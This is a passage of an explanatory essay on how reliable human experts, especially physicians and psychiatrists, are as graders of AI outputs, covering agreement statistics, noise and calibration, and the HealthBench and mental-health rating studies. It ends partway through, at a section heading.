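# Does subject expertise make people reliable graders of AI outputs?

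## What it means for a grader to be reliable

AI companies depend on people to judge what their systems produce. A grader is a person who reads a model's answer and gives a verdict on it, such as pass or fail, seven out of ten, or better or worse than another answer. A specialist is a grader with professional training or experience in the subject of the answer, such as a cardiologist reading advice about chest pain. Many papers use the term "domain expert" instead.

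Developers use graders' verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, graders compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward signal to those choices, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn a high reward. Graders also score models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing systems. Researchers use human verdicts to check automated graders, which are AI models that grade outputs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to compare the automated grader's ratings with those of human judges and treat the human ratings as the gold standard. A mistake in the human verdicts can therefore carry over into the model, its benchmark score, and the automated grader meant to catch such mistakes.

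In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese-language feature about professionals who teach AI to do their jobs, 科技迷M (2026) explains why AI companies pay for their expertise. A computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn to program by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what counts as doing the job well. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit them, reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

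The professionals often write a rubric, a list of criteria against which a grader scores an output. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the grader only picks the better of two outputs. Both are expensive when the graders are specialists. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 verdicts from practising attorneys on 30 legal tasks and valued the attorneys' time at roughly $48,500.

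### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

"Reliable" can refer to three separate properties of a grader. Inter-rater agreement is whether graders give the same verdict on the same output, accuracy is whether their verdicts are right, and calibration is whether they know which of their verdicts are likely to be wrong. A grader can have any one of these without the others.

Agreement is the easiest to measure, since it takes only two graders and no answer key. Even so, Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey of 135 papers on machine-generated text in which only 18% included any analysis of agreement. Agreement limits how accurate two graders can be on average, but it does little to show that they are accurate. Suppose each answer is either acceptable or not, and two graders disagree on 20 answers out of 100. One of them is wrong in each disagreement, so at least 20 of their 200 verdicts are wrong,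 and their average accuracy can't be above 90%. On the other 80 answers, they may both be right or both be wrong. If they were both wrong every time, their average accuracy would be 10%.

We should expect specialists to share some errors because they learned from the same textbooks and follow the same professional guidelines. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, warns that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely while amplifying a bias they all hold, and that oversimplified instructions can also produce high agreement. Yang and colleagues have a related worry, that graders may converge on surface features only loosely connected to quality. For example, two lawyers who both prefer the longer memo can get the same agreement score as two who both noticed a missing clause.

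Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. James lists among its causes real ambiguity in the material, vague criteria, differences of preference and even the design of the grading interface. Two careful doctors could disagree about whether a reply to a frightened patient should open with reassurance or with the danger signs, and neither need be mistaken. The 90% ceiling no longer applies in such a case, since it assumed one right verdict per answer. Graders can also be careless. James reviews evidence that flat pay per item rewards speed and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments. But superficial judgments can increase agreement, because hurried people rely on the same obvious cues.

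Measuring graders' accuracy requires a source of truth other than the graders themselves, and in many professions a good one is hard to find. Yang and colleagues point out that the outcome of a court case is a poor guide to the quality of a brief, because strong briefs can lose on bad facts and weak ones can win when the law plainly favours one side. So they had a model write answers at deliberately different levels of quality, then tested whether the attorneys could recover the intended order. Other studies use an answer key, but specialists usually wrote it, and they can be wrong too.

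### Kappa, alpha and intraclass correlation

The plainest measure of agreement is the percentage of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters graders whenever most outputs get the same verdict anyway. Take two graders who each pass 80 answers out of 100 and who agree on 80 of them:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 10 | 10 |

Agreement of 80% sounds respectable. Now imagine that both graders had passed 80% of the answers at random, without reading any. They would both pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree 68% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that luck:

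kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance. The table shows that grader B failed only 10 of the 20 answers that grader A failed, so this pair is not reliable for catching bad answers.

A widely used scale from 1977 labels a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and one between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate". The cut-offs reflect little more than their inventors' opinion, and James notes that not all researchers accept them.

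The same graders can have higher raw agreement but lower kappa on one set of outputs than on another. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, two native speakers labelled each model output as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. In one task, their raw agreement was highest on Qwen3-235B's outputs, at 94%, but their kappa was lowest there, at 0.58. On GPT-4.1's outputs, raw agreement was 91.5% and kappa was 0.84. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 86% for Qwen3-235B and 47% for GPT-4.1. Presumably both graders gave most of Qwen3-235B's outputs the same label, so they would have agreed on most of them even by chance.

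Researchers disagree about how much luck to subtract. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes Cohen's method as an "always guess" model, in which chance agreement is what two graders would reach if they guessed on every item while keeping their overall pass rates. Real graders presumably guess only when they are stuck. Gwet's AC1, which James recommends considering when one verdict dominates, uses a lower estimate of chance agreement and comes to about 0.71 for the hundred answers in the table. The same verdicts therefore make the graders look mediocre by Cohen's kappa but decent by AC1. So a kappa means little unless the reader also knows how often the graders passed answers.

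Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the graders' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders, with missing grades, and with numerical scores, where the researcher can count a three-point difference as worse than a one-point difference. Alpha is 0 when graders disagree exactly as much as chance predicts, and negative when they disagree more. For example, if half of all verdicts are passes, chance alone would produce disagreement on about half the answers. If the graders disagree on 60 in 100, alpha is about 1 − 0.6/0.5 = −0.2. A clearly negative alpha usually means that the graders are applying opposed standards, such as one rewarding caution and another penalizing it. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on data, and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

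For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) gives its general form as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. With graders, the variance of interest is normally the real difference in quality between outputs, and the rest comes from the graders and random error. If real differences contribute four units of variance and everything else contributes one, the ICC is 0.8.

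The ICC has more than one version, and the choice matters when some graders are harsher than others. Suppose one grader gives three answers 3, 5 and 7 points, and a harsher colleague gives them 1, 3 and 5. The consistency version is a perfect 1, because both graders rank the answers identically and put the same gaps between them. The absolute-agreement version is only 0.67, because it also counts the two-point difference in harshness. That difference doesn't affect which answer is picked as best, but with a pass mark of 4, the middle answer passes with the first grader and fails with the second.

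Researchers can also calculate the share of the variation that comes from who did the grading. A low figure is better in that case, so interpreting an ICC requires knowing which source of variation it refers to.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A grader is well calibrated if their confidence in their verdicts matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the verdicts they give with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration matters because a company can send doubtful verdicts to someone else for a second look only if graders can say which ones are doubtful.

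The Brier score measures how accurate a grader's stated probabilities are. For each verdict, it takes the stated probability that the verdict is right, subtracts 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose a grader is 90% sure of each of ten verdicts and right on seven. The seven right verdicts add 0.1² = 0.01 each and the three wrong ones add 0.9² = 0.81 each, which averages to 0.25. Someone who says 50% every time also scores 0.25, so overconfidence has cancelled the grader's whole advantage over a coin flip. If the grader had said 70% every time, the score would have been 0.21.

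A score of 0.21 still isn't impressive, because a grader who reports 70% confidence in every verdict gives no hint of which three to recheck. If the same grader had reported 90% on the seven right verdicts and 50% on the three wrong ones, the score would have fallen to 0.082, with accuracy unchanged at seven out of ten. Someone who tosses a coin for each verdict and reports 50% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but is no use as a grader because they aren't judging the outputs at all.

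### Three kinds of noise

The most widely used vocabulary for describing how graders disagree comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy expert Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". The word "unwanted" excludes matters of taste. Kahneman contrasts noise with bias, which is the average error. Graders show bias if they all score an answer two points too high, and noise if their scores scatter around the right value.

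Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer. They give the same case to many people who work separately and look at how much their answers vary, which the book calls a noise audit. Sibony describes one at an investment firm whose analysts all valued the same company from the same accounts. Any two valuations differed by 44% on average, and the firm's leaders had no idea the gap was so large. A noise audit can't detect a bias that everybody shares, however, and averaging several independent verdicts reduces noise without reducing that bias.

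Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds. Level noise is consistent leniency or harshness, as with the grader who gave 1, 3 and 5. Stable pattern noise is a person's lasting reaction to particular kinds of case. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and has since sent every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments from one time to the next, caused by tiredness, haste or mood.

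Occasion noise can be large among trained professionals. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons gave opinions on the same test cases at different times. In 12 of the 19 cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed. The surgeons also differed from one another, reaching more than 90% agreement on only 5 of the 19 cases.

The three kinds of noise call for different remedies. A developer can correct level noise by adding points to a harsh grader's scores. Reducing stable pattern noise requires several graders per output or clearer criteria. Addressing occasion noise requires the same grader to grade the same output twice. Evidence on this is thin for AI grading, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found no data in existing benchmarks on how often human graders agree with themselves. Without repeat grades, researchers cannot separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise. Borgohain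 and Mariathas (2026) therefore had to treat the two as a single remainder when they analysed physicians' verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

Language models can grade the same item differently each time, so they lack the consistency that made Sibony hope in 2021 that algorithms would eliminate noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on the same conversations, and the most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to audit automated graders for occasion noise too.

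### Specialists, trained generalists and crowd workers

Specialists, crowd workers and trained generalists all grade AI outputs. Companies hire crowd workers through online marketplaces, and these workers have little or no training. Trained generalists have no background in the subject, but they have learned how to evaluate and passed a test on it. Evaluation training teaches people what each criterion means and how it applies to sample cases with known verdicts, and shows them where they went wrong.

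Knowing a subject and knowing how to evaluate are different skills. A cardiologist may spot a dangerous dose at once but be unsure whether a correct but rambling answer deserves six points or eight, while a trained generalist may apply the scale steadily and miss the dose. James reports that specialists are often essential in legal text and similar fields because they apply technical concepts consistently, but that the pooled verdicts of non-specialists can be highly reliable for simpler tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence. James also reports that beginners become more consistent with structured feedback, curated examples and practice. Some researchers also give non-specialists a model's help, as in "sandwiching" experiments, where non-specialists supervise a model that knows more than they do and specialists check the result.

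The trouble is that comparisons between these groups tend to mix the two skills together. Specialists in a study may also get better pay, a longer briefing and more time per answer than crowd workers do, so if their verdicts turn out better, subject knowledge is only one candidate explanation. SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalysed, shows how much can depend on procedure. In a first round its expert graders reached a kappa of 0.413, *below* the crowd workers' 0.492. In a second round the experts reached 0.713. They can hardly have learned much more about the subject between rounds, so the gain probably came from how they did the grading. (Whether their verdicts also became more accurate is a separate matter, which kappa can't settle.)

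To separate the effect of subject expertise from that of evaluation training, researchers would need to compare specialists and non-specialists, each with and without that training. All four groups would grade the same outputs, and the researchers would check the grades against correct answers that none of the graders had supplied.

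## Physicians grading health answers: HealthBench

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Arora and colleagues built it with 262 physicians. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI also published tens of thousands of verdicts by individual physicians on AI answers, so outsiders can study the graders as well as the models.

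The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) uses these rubrics to score Google's AI Overviews and quotes two of the criteria. An answer gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. An automated grader, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets.

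To check GPT-4.1's grading, Arora and colleagues gave physicians the same job. A physician read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, then marked the criterion "met" or "not met". The check used only HealthBench's 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations, such as referring the user to emergency care when needed. Most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation, including 85% of those in Agnoli and colleagues' sample.

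Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians chose "met" 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

### How closely the physicians agreed

A split on 22.5% of cases means agreement on 77.5%, but two graders who both choose "met" 77% of the time would often agree by luck. If every case had two graders with that same pass rate, 400 typical cases would look like this:

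| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **First physician: met** | 263 | 45 |
| **First physician: not met** | 45 | 47 |

Chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, so kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or roughly 0.36. The bottom row of the table shows that when one physician decided an answer had failed a criterion, the other agreed in 47 of 92 cases (51%).

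The 0.36 is approximate because some cases had three to five graders. More graders make a split more likely, and one dissenter among five makes the case count as a dispute even though most pairs of graders agree. Borgohain and Mariathas's estimate of average disagreement falls from 22.7% to 22.0% when they count pairs of graders instead of cases, which would put kappa at about 0.38. The calculation also pools criteria that are easy to meet with ones that are hard to meet, so some of that kappa can come simply from both physicians knowing which criteria answers usually fail.

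Arora and colleagues used a different measure, macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts so that the rarer one counts as much as the common one. When two graders use a verdict equally often, its F1 is the share of one grader's uses that the other matches. In the table, F1 is 263/308 = 0.85 for "met" and 47/92 = 0.51 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.68. Agnoli and colleagues calculated physicians' agreement with one another directly, on 3,000 of the published cases, and got 0.681.

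The macro F1 of 0.68 is higher than the kappa of 0.36 only because the two measures score the same verdicts on different scales. Two graders who guessed at random while keeping the 77% pass rate would score 0.5 on macro F1 and 0 on kappa. Whenever both graders have the same pass rate, kappa equals 2 × macro F1 − 1.

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the original paper reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. These figures are probably macro F1 scores written as percentages, since the physicians' macro F1 ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's seven themes. They can't be raw agreement, which is about 77.5% overall and at least 70% in every theme.

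### Agreement with the automated grader

GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts in the original study and 0.707 in Agnoli and colleagues' rerun. Both are slightly above the 0.681 that physicians scored against each other. If GPT-4.1 judged criteria "met" about as often as the physicians did, 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 and raw agreement of about 79%.

HealthBench can't show how accurately GPT-4.1 or a physician grades, or whether they are equally accurate, because nobody independently established which of the 29,511 verdicts were right.

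Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physician disagreement mechanically caps the score an automated grader can reach, and that 0.709 reflects this cap. There is a cap, but it is higher than that. On the 77.5% of cases without a dispute, an ideal grader could match both physicians, and on a disputed case with two graders it would match one of them. It could therefore agree with individual physicians up to about 89% of the time, ten points more than GPT-4.1 managed. (Some of the physicians' agreement is luck, so the realistic maximum is a little lower.)

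Graders can also give the same verdict for different reasons, and a table of "met" and "not met" verdicts would count this as agreement. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find medical answers that left out important information. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one example, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, and the model wanted warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The three models were modest even for early 2026, so stronger graders may do better.

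GPT-4.1's result on HealthBench also does not carry over to other models and tasks. *When Rubrics Fail* notes that Arora and colleagues had tuned the benchmark and its prompts to GPT-4.1. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared frontier models with physicians on five grading tasks, and no model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on every task. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini matched the physicians' average of 74%, while Claude and GPT-5 scored 28–30%.

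### Where the variation comes from

Two physicians can split on a case because one is stricter, because the criterion is vague, or because of something about that particular answer. To compare these sources, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and modelled each verdict as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

The overall average was 0.758. A lenient physician has a positive leniency term, and a criterion that most answers fail has a negative easiness term. The remainder is whatever is left after subtracting the other terms from the actual verdict. The model then estimates how much each term varies:

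| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% attributed to the physician is level noise, and a developer would gain little here by correcting for it. When Borgohain and Mariathas discarded the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points.

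The physicians still differed in strictness. A variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a fairly lenient physician would pass about 82% of cases and a fairly strict one about 69%. That 13-point gap could matter a great deal if all of a model's answers went to the strict physician. Differences in strictness account for so little of the total variance because individual yes-or-no verdicts vary so much anyway.

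The 81.8% includes differences between individual cases, so Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise when they treat all of it as pattern noise and occasion noise. Their model has no term for the individual case. If an answer overlooks an obvious emergency, both physicians may mark the referral criterion "not met". They agree completely, but both verdicts are far below the average for that criterion, and that gap is included in the 81.8%.

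The kappa calculated earlier gives a rough idea of how much of the remainder is like this. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa is approximately the share of the variation that two graders of the same case have in common, so a kappa of 0.36 means that they don't share about 64% of it. Since the remainder is 82%, at least 18 points of it must be real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. Most of the rest is disagreement, which is a lot for trained specialists answering a yes-or-no question.

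No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't show how much of that disagreement is stable pattern noise rather than occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest from this that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of the remainder, but that is a guess based on a different task.

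Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled whether physicians disagreed with each other, rather than whether they chose "met". Which criterion the physicians were grading explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but physicians disagree about nearly all of them. Criteria that call for a value judgment, such as whether something is "appropriate", produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones.

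Better-written criteria may still help, since all 34 criteria in this dataset are general. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared AI graders on general and question-specific HealthBench criteria and found much higher agreement on the question-specific ones. It is easier to check whether an answer mentions a particular drug interaction than whether it gives enough context. If physicians are similar, they would disagree on fewer than 22.5% of the question-specific criteria, which make up most of the benchmark.

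### What predicted disagreement

Physicians disagreed most about answers of borderline quality. Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of "met" verdicts as a proxy for quality and found a disagreement rate of 38.5% where that share was below half, against 1.9% where it was above 94%. In a fitted curve, disagreement was highest in the middle of the quality range and fell towards both ends. This pattern is partly circular, because a case with one "met" and one "not met" verdict has a share of 50% by definition. When they excluded each case from its own quality estimate, the pattern remained but explained only 3.0% of the variation.

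Other evidence makes the borderline effect believable. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark modelled on HealthBench, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about the same answers. The cases with low agreement often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when a patient should go to hospital. Presumably some graders give credit for what an answer implies, while others want it spelled out.

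Missing context was the other notable predictor. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. "Reducible" uncertainty comes from missing information or ambiguous phrasing, which the user could clear up. "Irreducible" uncertainty means that medicine itself has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases:

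| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in dispute | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of conversations with missing information and 13.2% of those without uncertainty. The odds of a dispute (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were therefore about two and a half times as high when information was missing, at 0.39 compared with 0.15. A second set of labels shows a similar pattern, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of cases that had enough.

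Suppose a user asks only whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day. A physician who pictures a healthy 30-year-old may accept a reassuring answer, while one who pictures an elderly patient with kidney disease may reject it. When the evidence itself is unsettled, however, both physicians may know that and want the answer to include that uncertainty.

Giving graders more information about the patient, or telling them what to assume, might reduce disagreement. However, nobody tested this by adding the missing details to a conversation and grading it again. Conversations with missing information may differ from the others in many other ways, including which of the general criteria apply to them. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes would probably remain even if the effect is entirely causal.

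Borgohain and Mariathas found little else that helped predict disputes. They trained models to predict them and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random disputed case a higher risk than a random undisputed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Models using simple features such as answer length scored 0.58, and those using numerical representations of the full text scored 0.485, no better than chance. A study of eye images from diabetic patients reported an AUC of 0.78. A company that wanted to send only the contentious health answers to a third physician would therefore struggle to identify them in advance.

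### Grading within one's own specialty

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagreed less when a case fell within their own specialty, and found no detectable difference (p = 0.40). If subject expertise makes graders more reliable, there should presumably be a difference, with a cardiologist doing better on heart questions than on skin questions.

This is weak evidence that specialty doesn't matter. The published data doesn't include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them by having a language model assign each conversation to a specialty, then assuming that each physician's specialty was the most common one among their other cases. On average, that specialty covered only 42% of a physician's cases. Family medicine and internal medicine made up 41% of the conversations, so a cardiologist who received mostly general questions would be classified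 as a family doctor. Such mistakes mix the two groups and make any real difference between them look smaller. Borgohain and Mariathas call the test underpowered.

The test also measures disagreement instead of error, and a cardiologist who notices a heart problem that a dermatologist missed creates a dispute.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) matched graders to questions by specialty, using a national registry. The 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions that other physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. Agreement was still low. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources and completeness, and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

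Feng and colleagues also report agreement of 74% to 77%, but they counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale. Two people choosing points at random would manage that 52% of the time. The study had no group of physicians grading outside their specialty, so it can't show whether matching helped. It does show that matching isn't enough to produce close agreement. (OpenEvidence ran the survey and its own tool came first, which is a reason for caution about the ranking, though less so about the disagreement.)

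Weak evidence suggests that specialty affects how willing physicians are to commit to a judgment. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians judged which of two simulated patients was more realistic in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, called 22 pairs "comparable", mostly those outside gastroenterology. Agreement was much higher on the other 19. But this is only one physician, and excluding a grader's undecided verdicts would tend to raise agreement regardless of specialty.

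HealthBench also has no graders without medical training, so it can't show how much more reliable its physicians are, if at all, than trained generalists would be on the same cases.

### Other grading tasks and later versions

Physicians can agree more closely than they did on HealthBench. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers to clinical questions were correct. Their average kappa was 0.61, with raw agreement of 84%. The same physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Asking graders whether an answer is correct may therefore produce more agreement than asking whether it meets a general standard. But the two studies used different answers and different physicians, which could also explain the higher agreement.

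*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) found wide disagreement among clinicians using a more detailed scale. Fifteen clinicians rated 200 AI outputs and 50 replies that physicians had posted on Reddit. The AI outputs included health advice, letters between doctors, and images and videos. Three or four clinicians rated each one on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and empathy. They used a four-point scale, with a "not applicable" option, to show how far they agreed that the output was satisfactory on each quality.

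Across the four types of task, pairs of clinicians gave exactly the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four points into "agree" and "disagree", the figures rose to 59.3% to 79.6%. They conclude that many of the differences were about strength of opinion, not direction. That is partly right, but merging categories also makes chance agreement more likely. Even after merging, about 40% of pairs on the task with the lowest agreement differed on whether the output was satisfactory or whether the question applied.

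These clinicians had advantages that most paid graders lack. All were investigators on the study, and they had detailed instructions and, where necessary, a meeting to practise using the scale. They had to imagine an expert's ideal answer before rating each output, but only three of the 15 said they were very confident they could do this, and eight were "somewhat confident".

OpenAI has since expanded its use of physicians. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model answers and that OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and other criteria. In 2026 the company also released HealthBench Professional, a harder benchmark for clinical work that uses several levels of physician scoring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited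 time and web access scored 43.7 on it, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's tool for clinicians scored 59.0.

The physicians' low score could mean that their answers were poor, or that physicians who write criteria expect things other competent physicians would leave out. More reviews can show which explanation is right only if, for some answers, several physicians judge the same answer independently and their verdicts are checked against patient outcomes or another source of truth.

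## Three psychiatrists rating replies about mental health

The published HealthBench verdicts don't include reasons, so they can't show why two physicians disagreed about an answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate the same AI replies, then interviewed them about their scores. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they hold different philosophies of care, and that averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them believes in.

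Agreement is hard to reach in psychiatry. Psychiatrists diagnose mainly from what patients report and how they behave, and use biological tests mostly to rule out other explanations. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder. Those clinicians had met the patient, whereas someone grading a chatbot sees only a few paragraphs of text.

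### The rubric and the calibration session

The research team wrote messages from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of harm a bad reply could cause, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with a delusion or punishing behaviour typical of ADHD. The messages also varied in how ill the user was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 replies.

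Jafari and colleagues built the rubric by reviewing existing rubrics for AI health answers and for human therapists, and merging them into eight factors. Two concern safety (how severe the potential harm is, and how likely). The other six are correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability. Each factor has a five-point scale with a written description of every point. On severity of harm, for example, 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm.

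The three psychiatrists had all trained in the US and had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose people who differed in subspecialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treat. Before grading, the three spent 90 minutes together discussing what each point on the scales meant, rating practice replies and talking over their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 1,080 sets of ratings, or 8,640 scores. The ratings therefore test whether shared professional training, a detailed rubric and a joint practice session are enough to produce agreement.

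### How far apart they were

They mostly didn't. The table gives the ICC for a single grader (the absolute-agreement version), Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average score:

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
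| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Any ICC below 0.40 counts as poor under a common guideline. The eight ICCs average about 0.21, so about a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies.

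The ICC is low partly because the replies were so similar in quality. Most of the averages are near 4, so a one-point disagreement between raters is enough to outweigh the real differences between replies. *PsychAgent* (2026), which includes human ratings of an AI counsellor, makes a similar point about kappa when scores bunch at the top of the scale. If some of the 360 replies had encouraged suicide, all three psychiatrists would presumably have given those a 1, and the ICC would have risen without anyone changing their standards. The low figures show that the psychiatrists couldn't agree on which of many fairly good replies were better, but they aren't evidence that a psychiatrist would miss a dangerous one.

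The alpha of −0.203 on boundaries could mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, as Jafari and colleagues conclude, or that some psychiatrists were consistently harsher than others. Suppose one grader gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. Their scores for a reply never match, while two drawn at random from all their scores would match about half the time. They therefore agree less than chance would predict, which makes alpha negative, even though they never rank two replies in opposite orders.

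Something close to this happened, as C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 replies. C's score had little to do with A's. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A rated 4, a figure Jafari and colleagues stress, but also to 89% of the others. The ICC for boundaries is also slightly above zero, which it wouldn't be if the psychiatrists had tended to rank the replies in opposite orders.

Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement on each topic by calculating how far the three psychiatrists' scores for a reply lay, on average, from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. Replies about ADHD had the lowest average deviation, at 0.461. The average was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The paper describes these two as the most disputed topics, although the average for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. Seven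 of the ten most disputed individual replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about those on ADHD, but only by 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), and each topic had just 36 replies. The gap between A and C on boundaries was much larger, at 1.69 points. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that specialists agree most where a mistake could be fatal. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and in how directive they want a model to be with someone in crisis.

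### What the psychiatrists said they were doing

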